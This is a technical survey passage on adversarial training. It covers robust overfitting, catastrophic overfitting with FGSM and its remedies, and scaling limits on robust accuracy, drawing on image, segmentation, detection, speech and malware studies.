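Peng and Yang reached a related result for noisy data and a much wider range of models. An attacker can move a test input close to a training example whose wrong label the model has memorised. More training data puts more of these examples within the attacker's reach, so a model that fits its training data exactly can become less robust as the dataset grows.

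### What the explanations predict elsewhere

None of these explanations mentions pixels, so each has consequences for other tasks. The entries below are inferences from the explanations, not results.

| Explanation | When robust accuracy should decline | Segmentation and detection | Speech | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses | The model outgrows a training attack of fixed strength | Likely with a fixed ε | Likely, unless the bound is tiny | Likely when the attack has a fixed budget |
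| Hard examples | Training lasts long enough to fit the hardest examples | Likely in long runs on small datasets | Likely in long runs | Unlikely within one epoch |
| Label noise | The allowed changes blur the correct answer | Likely for small objects and similar classes | Weak when the words stay clear | Weak when the edited program is still malicious |
| Exact fit | The model can fit all its altered training data | More likely on small datasets | More likely on small datasets | More likely with many features and few programs |

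Malware would be the best test of the label-noise explanation, because a malicious program that still works after editing is still malicious. But if the detector's input is only a list of yes/no features, the edited program may have the same list as a harmless one, and then the correct label is uncertain from those features alone.

### Segmentation: longer training mostly helped

Croce and colleagues trained several segmentation models for two different numbers of epochs, and the table compares pairs that differ only in that number. All of these models used five attack steps and ε = 4/255 in training. Segmenter is a transformer-based design.

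| Dataset, model and starting backbone | Epochs | Clean pixels, % | Pixels at 4/255, % | mIoU at 4/255 | Pixels at 8/255, % | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, UPerNet, ordinary | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 59.0 | 65.3 | 28.2 |
| VOC, UPerNet, ordinary | 300 | 92.8 | 88.6 | 64.8 | 71.5 | 35.1 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, robust | 32 | 68.8 | 56.2 | 13.7 | 30.6 | 5.0 |
| ADE20K, UPerNet, robust | 128 | 70.5 | 55.5 | 17.2 | 26.4 | 4.9 |
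| ADE20K, Segmenter, robust | 32 | 68.1 | 55.5 | 14.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 |
| ADE20K, Segmenter, robust | 128 | 69.1 | 55.3 | 14.9 | 33.3 | 5.3 |

On VOC, training for six times as long improved every score. The longer run made 300 passes through the 8,498 images, while the decline on CIFAR-10 began after about 100 passes. Robust overfitting should be easiest to see in long training on a small dataset, so this is fairly good evidence that the effect is weak on VOC at this bound.

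UPerNet on ADE20K shows little sign of robust overfitting, which is a decline in robustness to the attack used in training. The model was trained at 4/255, and between 32 and 128 epochs its robust pixel accuracy at that bound falls by only 0.7 points while its mIoU rises by 3.5. At 8/255, the pattern more closely resembles an overfitting classifier, with robust pixel accuracy falling by 4.2 points as clean accuracy rises by 1.7, but the model wasn't trained at that bound. Segmenter's results barely change at either bound.

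Each row also gives the result at the end of a separate run, with a learning rate that shrinks gradually throughout, so none of the pairs can show whether robustness peaked partway through. For example, the 300-epoch VOC model could have been even more robust at epoch 200.

On CIFAR-10, comparing only finished runs can understate robust overfitting. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), doubling the schedule from 200 to 400 epochs lowered robust accuracy by 0.64 points. With extra unlabelled data, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered it by 1.43 points. Rice and colleagues saw it drop 8.2 points within a single run. The settings differed, but a 200-epoch run may already be well past its peak robust accuracy, in which case comparing it with a longer run shows only the last part of the decline.

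### Detection, speech and malware: mostly not measured

The next table gives the length of adversarial training in the main experiments and what their results can show about a decline.

| Models | Adversarial training | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN on VOC | 24 epochs | A small drop when training lasts twice as long |
| SSD on VOC | 240 epochs | Long enough, but the scores are for finished detectors |
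| Li and colleagues, patch-resistant detectors on MS-COCO | 48 epochs | Scores for finished detectors |
| Huq and colleagues, speech | 25 epochs | Error rates for finished recognisers |
| Qi and colleagues, speech | 30,000 fine-tuning steps | Error rates for finished recognisers |
| Lucas and colleagues, raw-byte malware | At most one epoch | Three checkpoints, all too early |
| Al-Dujaili and colleagues, malware features | 150 epochs | Long enough, but they kept the best version |

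The only hint of robust overfitting in detection comes from Faster R-CNN. When Li and colleagues doubled the training time of their robust-backbone recipe, AP50 under the label attack fell by 1.0. Robust overfitting would produce a drop like this, but a one-point difference between two runs could easily be chance.

Short training schedules can hide robust overfitting even in image classifiers. Rice and colleagues trained a classifier with FGSM for 50 epochs, using a learning rate that rose and then fell to zero. It finished at 46.8%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run, and did not decline during training. When they trained for more epochs on the same kind of schedule, the decline returned. A detector trained for 24 epochs may likewise finish near its peak.

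Using a downloaded backbone may also hide robust overfitting. When Rice and colleagues continued training a released ImageNet classifier, its robust accuracy rose from 33.6% to 37.3% before it fell sharply. The released version's training had therefore ended before the decline, and a detector or segmentation model built on such a backbone would, in effect, start from early-stopped weights.

For malware, Lucas and colleagues trained their raw-byte detectors on each program at most about once, so the detectors had little chance to memorise any one program. Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained for much longer, but they kept the version with the lowest validation loss, which is a form of early stopping, so their results would not show any later decline.

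In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' antivirus experiment, robustness to the training attack had not declined by the last of the 15 cycles. However, this is not a strong test of robust overfitting, because the attacker produced new examples in every cycle and the task was easy.

Grosse and colleagues (2016) retrained an Android malware detector with increasing numbers of adversarial examples, and beyond some point the evasion rate rose again. This resembles robust overfitting but probably isn't, because they varied the amount of adversarial data, not the length of training. Too many unusual examples could harm a detector even if it trained for the ideal time.

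### Text and graphs

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) attacks a classifier of film-review sentences with short phrases that fool it on many inputs, retrains it on the results and repeats this 20 times. Accuracy after each attack trended upwards, with large swings between rounds. As in the antivirus experiment, each round used new attacks, so the model never trained for long on the same ones.

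*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) reports a pattern resembling robust overfitting in graph networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. On two datasets of scientific papers linked by citations, accuracy under attack rises, peaks and then falls during training, while clean accuracy levels off. But its theory links vulnerability to the number of training epochs in general, not to adversarial training. This is closer to the regression result of Donhauser and colleagues, in which a model trained on unaltered data loses robustness by fitting the data too closely.

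*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) compares ordinary and robust training on graphs. Under ordinary training, the margin by which the network withstands the worst allowed change shrinks over time. Robust training makes the network more robust and seems to prevent this decline, at least over the length of those runs.

Some of this research uses "overfitting" to mean a suspiciously good result rather than a decline during training. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies the word to a model whose accuracy stays near 82% however many links the attacker changes. The test items were part of the graph during training, so the model may not score as well on new items.

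### The run that would settle it

Researchers can test for robust overfitting by training a model well past the point where its robust accuracy on the training data stops rising, and saving a checkpoint after every epoch. They would measure robust accuracy on training and held-out data with the same attack and bound as in training, then test the best and last checkpoints with a much stronger attack. A fall in robust accuracy on held-out data alone, repeated over several random seeds, would be robust overfitting. If training accuracy has levelled off near its maximum and held-out accuracy hasn't fallen, the effect is absent under those conditions.

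Testing for robust overfitting in segmentation would take little more than repeating the 300-epoch VOC run and evaluating checkpoints along the way. The test should include a run at 8/255, because the decline in classifiers' robust accuracy grows with the perturbation bound, and a run with a sharp cut in the learning rate. Detection needs the same test, starting from both an ordinary and a robust backbone. For speech, the bound would have to be large enough to seriously degrade an undefended recogniser's performance.

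Malware detectors that read yes/no features are the best models for separating the causes because they need far less computation than detectors that read raw bytes. One could train the same network on the same programs twice, once against an attacker who can only add features and once against one who can change every feature by a small amount. If robust accuracy declined only in the second run, the perturbation set would be the likely cause. If it declined in both, the cause would have to be something the two runs share, such as fitting the altered training data too closely.

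## Catastrophic overfitting and weak attacks in training

Training an image classifier against a one-step attack takes far less computation than PGD training, but the classifier can lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks without warning, often within a single epoch, while still resisting the attack it trains on. Nobody appears to have observed such a collapse in detection, speech or malware. One segmentation model finished training with resistance to its training attack and almost none to stronger ones, but it is unclear whether it was ever robust to them. Some malware detection models have the broader problem of resisting the attack used in training but few others.

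*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as a sudden change at some epoch, when accuracy rises under the weaker attack used in training and falls under a stronger attack. Both changes appear on the training data as well as the test data, whereas in robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the training data keeps rising.

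A model can also overfit to its training attack gradually, or from the start, without ever collapsing. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by testing the model with a strong attack throughout training, and few outside image classification have done so.

### The collapse in image classifiers

Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with several versions of FGSM at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50-step PGD. The versions differed in the attack's starting point and the size of its single step.

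| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under PGD, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| Unaltered image, training stopped early | 8/255 | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.0 | 42.4 |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random | 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |
| Random, training stopped early | 16/255 | 70.9 | 40.4 |

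Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem, since the two collapsed classifiers score as well on unaltered images as the robust ones. To stop training in time, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images after each epoch and watched for a sudden drop in accuracy under the attack. This preserved much of the robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 14 or 15 points, because training ended so soon.

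Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in finer detail by saving the network's weights at least every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The only advance warning was a growing difference between the directions in which FGSM and PGD changed each image. The cosine between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical, fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

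Pan also found that a weak multi-step attack can fail to reveal the collapse. Accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD while robustness to ten-step PGD disappeared.

### Why one step stops working

FGSM finds the worst change only if the loss is nearly linear within the bound. A more accurate approximation adds a term for curvature, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

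FGSM maximises the gradient term and ignores the curvature term. Doubling ε doubles the gradient term but quadruples the curvature term, so a single step becomes less reliable as ε grows.

For example, suppose a two-class classifier has a loss of 0.5 + 0.24t − 0.03t² after the image moves t brightness levels in the FGSM direction. The classifier is wrong when the loss exceeds 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below one half.

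- At t = 0 the loss is 0.5, so the classifier is right.
- The gradient at t = 0 predicts that a full step to t = 8 will raise the loss to 2.42.
- The actual loss at t = 8 is 0.5 again, so FGSM does no damage.
- PGD with steps of 2 reaches t = 4, where the loss is 0.98 and the classifier is wrong.

Once the loss has this shape, training on FGSM examples is almost the same as training on clean images. FGSM accuracy and clean accuracy both rise, but nothing in training removes the weakness at t = 4. This would explain why classifiers rarely recover from the collapse on their own.

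Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli confirmed part of this account by plotting which class the network predicts as an image moves in the FGSM direction. After the collapse, a new region of wrong predictions appeared close to the image, and small FGSM steps fooled the network more often than full ones.

They also produced a collapse with a different one-step attack, DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the nearest wrong answer and moves the image about that far. The attack's steps became too short to do any harm, and no new region appeared in the attack's direction. The two failures have different geometry, but in both, training makes the attack harmless without making the model robust.

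### Random starts, aligned gradients and larger noise

Wong and colleagues suggested that FGSM examples lack variety. A full step from the unaltered image changes each pixel by only −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network may learn to resist only those values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) by forcing PGD's changes to the same extreme values, and training did not collapse. They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the average change smaller.

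It helps only up to a point. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli summarise them, plain FGSM training failed at bounds above 6/255 and training with a random start failed above 9/255. Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\Big)$$

Here η is a random change within the bound, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is linear within the bound, the gradient is the same everywhere in it and the penalty is zero. GradAlign prevented the collapse at larger bounds and matched the clean accuracy of ten-step PGD training. But it takes about three times as long as FGSM training, because it has to differentiate a gradient.

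N-FGSM gets similar results without the extra computation. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues introduced it in *Make Some Noise* (2022), where they noted that clipping weakens an attack that starts from a random point. If noise raises a pixel by 6 levels and FGSM raises it by another 8, clipping the total to the bound of 8 leaves only 2 levels of the attack. N-FGSM therefore adds noise of up to twice the bound, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result.

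The resulting changes are larger on average than those from FGSM with an ordinary random start, yet training doesn't collapse at bounds where it does with the older method. This counts against the idea that a random start works by making the changes smaller. Larger steps without more noise still caused a collapse, so the noise itself seems to matter.

De Jorge and colleagues also found that the collapse isn't limited to one-step attacks. Two-step PGD training and free adversarial training both failed at larger bounds on all three small image datasets they tried. N-FGSM remained stable in those experiments but fell further behind ten-step PGD as the bound grew.

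N-FGSM also failed in later tests at still larger bounds. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) compared it with methods that limit how far a network's outputs can move. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel may take. It then calculates the lowest and highest possible value at every layer, which gives an upper limit on the loss for any allowed change. Training on that limit uses no attack that the network could overfit to. De Palma and colleagues added ForwAbs, a simpler penalty on the same kind of range, to N-FGSM.

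The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a seven-layer network, averaged over five runs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.8 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.9 | 17.6 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| IBP | 29.4 | 21.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| Five-step PGD | 37.3 | 18.2 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.1 | 21.1 | 15.1 | 6.2 |

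The 7.1% for N-FGSM at 16/255 has a margin of error of more than 11 points, so some runs probably collapsed while others didn't. IBP slightly outperforms ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10 at the two larger bounds but does worse on CIFAR-100. De Palma and colleagues say that tuning for robustness at such large bounds greatly reduces clean accuracy.

### Causing the collapse by changing the images

Curvature explains how FGSM fails but not why the network becomes so curved. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, traced the cause partly to the training images. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 image. The pattern depended only on the image's class, so a network could learn to read the label from it. They then trained with FGSM at bounds of 4/255 and 6/255, where training on the original images doesn't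 collapse.

The result depended on the strength of the pattern, β:

- When β was much smaller than ε, an attacker could easily overwrite the pattern. The network ignored it, and robustness was about the same as on the original pictures.
- When β was much larger than ε, the attacker couldn't hide the pattern. The network relied on it and was highly robust.
- When β was close to ε, training collapsed and robust accuracy fell to zero.

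In the last case, the pattern is easy to learn but isn't safe to rely on alone, so a robust network has to combine it with the picture. To test what the network used, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues put the pattern of one class on pictures of another. The network used both the picture and the pattern before the collapse, but only the pattern afterwards, as an ordinarily trained network does.

Curvature rose steeply at first under both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off with PGD but kept rising rapidly with FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. The researchers then removed everything in the images that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network no longer had to combine the two. After this change, curvature stayed low, and no combination of β and ε caused a collapse.

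The geometry of the loss therefore explains only part of the collapse, because training with the same network, attack and bound can collapse or not depending on the images. In another experiment that supports this, removing fine detail from the original CIFAR-10 images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training at 8/255 from 0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% that PGD training reached on the same blurred images. It didn't help at all at 16/255, so it works only at moderate bounds.

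These experiments used artificial patterns or small images, but the effect also appeared on larger images and with the ℓ2 norm. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with added patterns, collapsed networks seemed robust to multi-step PGD, and only AutoAttack revealed the failure.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* finds that a collapsed classifier has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden weakness that lets a particular trigger pattern control the model's answer. On this view, the network overfits to the pattern of its training attack as it would to a trigger.

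### Does the network gain anything by collapsing?

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the collapse a shortcut because it lets the network reach high accuracy without learning the harder, robust features. Pan's measurements suggest that the benefit is small. During training, Pan kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust while the current weights collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but reduced robustness by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift away from robustness because the training loss barely changes and so doesn't correct the drift.

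The two accounts may be compatible. A loss that is nearly flat around the time of the collapse can still slightly favour the easy features. The averaged weights may also have an unusually low loss, which would hide some of the gain over the actual weights just before the collapse.

Pan's remedy is to test the network with ten-step PGD after each epoch and, if robustness has dropped too far, replace the current weights with their running average. Pan applied it to a one-step method with extra terms that keep the network's outputs on clean and altered images similar. The reset reduced the share of CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed from half to none, and accuracy under AutoAttack with the reset was 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, the method slightly outperformed a multi-step reference with about half the computation. But the reset fails with plain FGSM training because the average drifts too.

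Other recent methods adjust the step size. SORA does this for each batch. Teymourian and colleagues also describe a 2025 method that sets the step size for each image, based on how closely the random starting noise matches the gradient. In the example above, a step of 4 would have found the harmful change that a step of 8 missed.

### Segmentation: the same end state, perhaps a different path

In segmentation, the closest match to catastrophic overfitting is Croce and colleagues' two-step, 50-epoch PASCAL VOC model, which had almost no robustness. The table compares it with the three models that did not fail this way and includes results at bounds larger than the 4/255 used in training.

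| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean pixels, % | At 4/255, % | At 8/255, % | At 12/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 | 9.3 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 | 22.0 |

The failed model looks much like a collapsed classifier. It trained only on attacked images, yet its pixel accuracy on clean images equals that of an ordinarily trained model. Most likely, the two-step attack had become nearly harmless, so the model was in effect training on clean images.

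A second model failed in the same way on ADE20K, labelling 0.4% of pixels correctly at 4/255 after 128 epochs. At 0.5/255 it kept 37% of its clean pixel accuracy, compared with 33% for an ordinary model on PASCAL VOC. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but two-step training seems to have given the ADE20K model almost no protection even against tiny changes.

The effect of longer training in segmentation fits less well with catastrophic overfitting as seen in image classifiers. De Jorge and colleagues note that two earlier studies found longer training makes classifiers more likely to collapse when trained using FGSM with a random start. In segmentation, increasing training from 50 epochs to 300 fixed the failure.

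The segmentation model also failed at a smaller bound than ImageNet classifiers did. De Jorge and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers with plain FGSM and reached a robust accuracy of 25.9% at 4/255, with collapse only at 6/255. The segmentation model failed at 4/255 even though it was trained with two steps, which should be a stronger attack than one. The segmentation attack may be weak for a different reason, since PGD on the summed loss does much of its optimization on pixels that are already misclassified.

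There are at least three possible histories for the failed segmentation model:

- It became robust and then collapsed, like the image classifiers.
- The attack was ineffective from the start, so the model never became robust.
- It collapsed early, and 50 epochs left too little time to recover.

The last possibility has some support, as Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli cite a study that credits the success of random-start FGSM to its ability to recover from such failures. The 300-epoch run also raised its learning rate over the first 30 epochs instead of the first 5, which may have mattered more than the extra training. Chance could also play a part, because Pan's one-step method collapsed in only half of its runs, and Croce and colleagues report one result for each setting.

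Croce and colleagues published the final scores but don't seem to have published robustness during training, so overfitting to a weak attack is the safer description of this result. Identifying a collapse would require repeating the 50-epoch run with several random seeds and testing each checkpoint with both the two-step attack and SEA. A model has collapsed if it first resists SEA and then suddenly stops, while its accuracy under the two-step attack jumps. If it never resists SEA, it was overfitting to the weak attack from the start.

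The robust backbone prevents the failure even with two steps and 50 epochs. A plausible reason, based on Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' account, is that the backbone already contains the harder features that a collapsed network stops using. But even without the failure, a weak attack isn't as good for training as a strong one. The three successful models are almost equal at 4/255, but at 8/255 the five-step model's pixel accuracy is 15 to 21 percentage points higher than that of the two-step models.

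### Detection: free training without a visible collapse

In detection, the most useful evidence comes from free adversarial training. This method collapsed on small images in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, but it made Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN about as robust as ten-step PGD did. Reusing each batch twice instead of four times reduced robustness somewhat, but not to near zero.

These detectors started from robust backbones, which may have protected them as they did in segmentation. Adversarially trained detectors with ordinary backbones were less robust, but they did not collapse completely either. The test used 20 small PGD steps, which is normally enough to expose a collapsed image classifier. However, the ImageNet experiment with added patterns shows that PGD can miss a collapsed classifier.

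Earlier detection studies can't settle the question, because they tested with FGSM or with PGD steps as large as the whole perturbation bound, and a collapsed model does well on both. The AARD defence failed once the attack took smaller steps, as a collapsed model would. But those steps also got past its component for spotting adversarial images, so it may not have collapsed during training.

### Speech: one useful test, at a tiny bound

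A speech recogniser trained with FGSM and tested against no other attack could collapse without anyone noticing. This risk applies to the recogniser of Kürzinger and colleagues, who used single-step attacks for both training and testing. They varied the size of the training attacks at random, which should in principle make a collapse less likely, because a network that resists only full-size steps would still do badly on smaller ones.

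Huq and colleagues' 100-step PGD test is more informative. Their FGSM-trained recogniser did about as well as the PGD-trained one under that test, so it had not collapsed. But the bound was tiny, and FGSM-trained image classifiers don't collapse at small bounds either.

The speaker-recognition system that did better on FGSM-altered recordings than on ordinary ones may have collapsed at a much larger bound. Label leaking could explain that result, but a collapse would also produce very high accuracy under FGSM, so the experiment is worth repeating with a PGD test after each epoch. Nobody appears to have done this for speech at a range of bounds.

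### Malware: gradual gains and narrow defences

Training raw-byte malware detectors on weak attacks protects them less than training on stronger ones, but it still gives some protection. Lucas and colleagues' attack that moves code evaded their original detector 90% of the time. Training on a single iteration of the attack reduced this to 30%, and training on ten iterations reduced it to 9%. If catastrophic overfitting had occurred, the success rate would have returned to near 90%.

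Short training doesn't explain this difference as easily as it might for robust overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's image classifier collapsed at about epoch 13, after roughly 2,500 weight updates, while Lucas and colleagues updated their malware detector up to 55,000 times. But their batches were much smaller, so the detector saw at most 220,000 altered programs, compared with the roughly 650,000 altered images the classifier had seen by the time it collapsed.

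The nature of the attack probably matters more. Even one iteration chooses edits separately for each function in the program, which is closer to a series of small steps than to one large FGSM step. The attacker also has a limited choice of working edits, so the detector may have fewer ways to make the attack harmless without becoming robust.

Malware detectors can still overfit to the attack used to train them. Most of the models that Al-Dujaili and colleagues trained on binary features resisted the attack they were trained against but failed against at least one other. Two of them missed more than 99% of malware under the attack that was most effective against them.

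These training attacks took 50 steps each, so too few steps can't be the reason. A more likely explanation is that each attack reaches only some of the allowed combinations of features, and the model learns to recognise those. Rounding with a random cut-off produces more varied examples and gave the most robust model. Random noise may help FGSM on images for a similar reason.

Loss of local linearity is also a poor explanation for weak attacks on yes/no features. Such a feature can only jump from 0 to 1, and even before training, the gradient at 0 may not reliably predict the loss at 1. A gradient attack can therefore be unreliable from the start, without any sudden change in the network. Al-Dujaili and colleagues reported results for finished models, so a collapse during training remains possible, but their results can be explained without one.

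Training on realistic attacks can produce the same kind of narrow defence. Bostani and colleagues' Android network learned to resist PK-Greedy but not EvadeDroid. PK-Greedy isn't a weak attack in the usual sense, and using more steps in training wouldn't fix the problem unless the extra steps also made the attack change other features.

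## Whether robust performance levels off

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still rising in 2024, but each further gain takes so much more computation and data that scaling alone is unlikely to solve the problem of adversarial examples. In the other tasks, nobody has trained enough models of different sizes to know whether a limit is near. Low robust scores in detection, and probably in segmentation, are due more to how little has been tried than to such a limit.

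Researchers use "plateau" for three different things:

- **A stalled leaderboard:** the best published score hardly changes from year to year.
- **Diminishing returns:** each doubling of model size, data or computation helps less than the last, perhaps because the score is approaching a ceiling.
- **Attack saturation:** a stronger training attack, with more steps or a larger bound, no longer makes the model more robust.

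Any of these kinds of leveling off can occur without the others. The top score on a leaderboard can stop rising because people stop submitting models, and a model can stop benefiting from stronger attacks but still benefit from more data.

### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

The best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47%, according to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). By 2023 the best model on RobustBench scored 71.1% under AutoAttack, a harder test. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised this to 73.7%. The top entry in Bunzel's 2026 table scores 75.3%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

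That entry uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. MeanSparse models also lead the other three RobustBench rankings that Bunzel examined, with 87.3% on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm, 62.1% on ImageNet and 44.8% on CIFAR-100.

Progress had therefore not stopped by 2024. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from that year, so the lack of higher scores since then may only mean that nobody has added a better model.

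### Why robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87%, so it generalised well except under attack. The team suspected that the dataset was too small, and proved that robustness can require far more data than ordinary accuracy does.

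Their proof uses an artificial problem with two classes. Each input has d numbers. The average input of one class is θ, the average of the other is −θ, and every number also contains random noise. They chose the amount of noise so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. If an attacker can move every number by up to a constant ε, the number of examples needed grows roughly as

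$$n \sim \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. Doubling ε quadruples the data needed. Going from a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072 numbers) to one of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528) multiplies it by seven.

No learning algorithm can avoid this requirement. A few noisy examples support only a small estimate of each coordinate of θ. If that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract it from a new input, and a learner that has seen only those examples can't tell the two classes apart.

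However, the result depends on the type of data. In a second problem, every number in an input is −1 or +1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of −1 and +1 can be robust after one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

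Malware features are often binary too, but rounding doesn't help because the attacker changes a feature from 0 to 1, so there is no small change to undo.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on increasing amounts of real data. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. A plateau in robust accuracy on a small dataset may therefore only reflect a lack of data.

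The extra data need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the model's errors on unaltered inputs and the changes in its answers when an attacker alters those inputs. Only the first part requires labels to measure. The paper proves that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning in the artificial problem can be almost as easy as ordinary learning. It also reports that using unlabelled data improved robustness on CIFAR-10.

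### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues removed the shortage of data by generating it. They trained WideResNets, a common type of image classifier, with between 6 million and 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. All the runs used ten-step PGD attacks with ε = 8/255. They then fitted formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, one of these formulas is

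$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where L is a test loss that combines clean and attacked performance, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the model and dataset grow, but ever more slowly. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data.

According to the formulas, the previous best model was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with less than a third as many weights, trained with the same amount of computation, then scored about one point higher. The 73.7% model used more computation and 500 million training samples.

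Scaling further also appears impractical. Robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the model with 73.7% robust accuracy, and it would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024.

The diminishing returns are well supported over the range Bartoldson and colleagues tested. The ceiling is much less certain, because it comes from extending the curves far beyond that range. For each of their three ways of fitting the results, the table gives the predicted loss at 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times the computation of their best model, and the final loss E where the formula has one.

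| Formula | Real synthetic images, at 10²⁵ | Real synthetic images, final | Perfect images, at 10²⁵ | Perfect images, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple power law | 0.50 | None | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| With terms for image quality | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Also allowing for overfitting to poor images | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three formulas as similar, but the formulas predict different limits. For actual synthetic images, the simple power law predicts a loss at 10²⁵ operations that is below the loss at which the other two level off. The ceiling on robust performance therefore depends on which formula still holds at scales nobody has tested. It also depends on image quality, since better images lower the final loss.

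The other evidence for a ceiling is human performance. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the 73.7% model, and on average they got about 64% right. Assuming they would have classified all the remaining images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%.

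The close match between the two 90% figures may be partly luck, because the human estimate comes from three people and from images designed to fool one particular network. But the invalid images show that some errors under attack are unavoidable at this bound, however a classifier is trained. This part of the limit comes from the perturbation set, so a smaller bound, or a rule that the object must stay recognisable, would raise the limit.

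### Stronger training attacks on classifiers

Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training attack throughout, so their results can't show whether strengthening the attack eventually stops helping. Schmidt and colleagues varied the perturbation bound used in training. On all three of their datasets, the largest training bound gave the best robust accuracy for almost every bound used in testing, although ordinary training usually gave the best clean accuracy. More attack steps can also help. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, ten-step PGD beat five-step PGD by almost three points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Neither of the last two studies found a point at which a stronger attack stopped helping.

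### Detection: the limit moves with the backbone

In object detection, robustness levels off with longer adversarial training if the backbone is an ordinary image classifier. Li and colleagues extended adversarial training on PASCAL VOC until robustness stopped improving. Detectors with a robust backbone did much better after a fifth of the training time, so the starting weights caused the plateau rather than the task.

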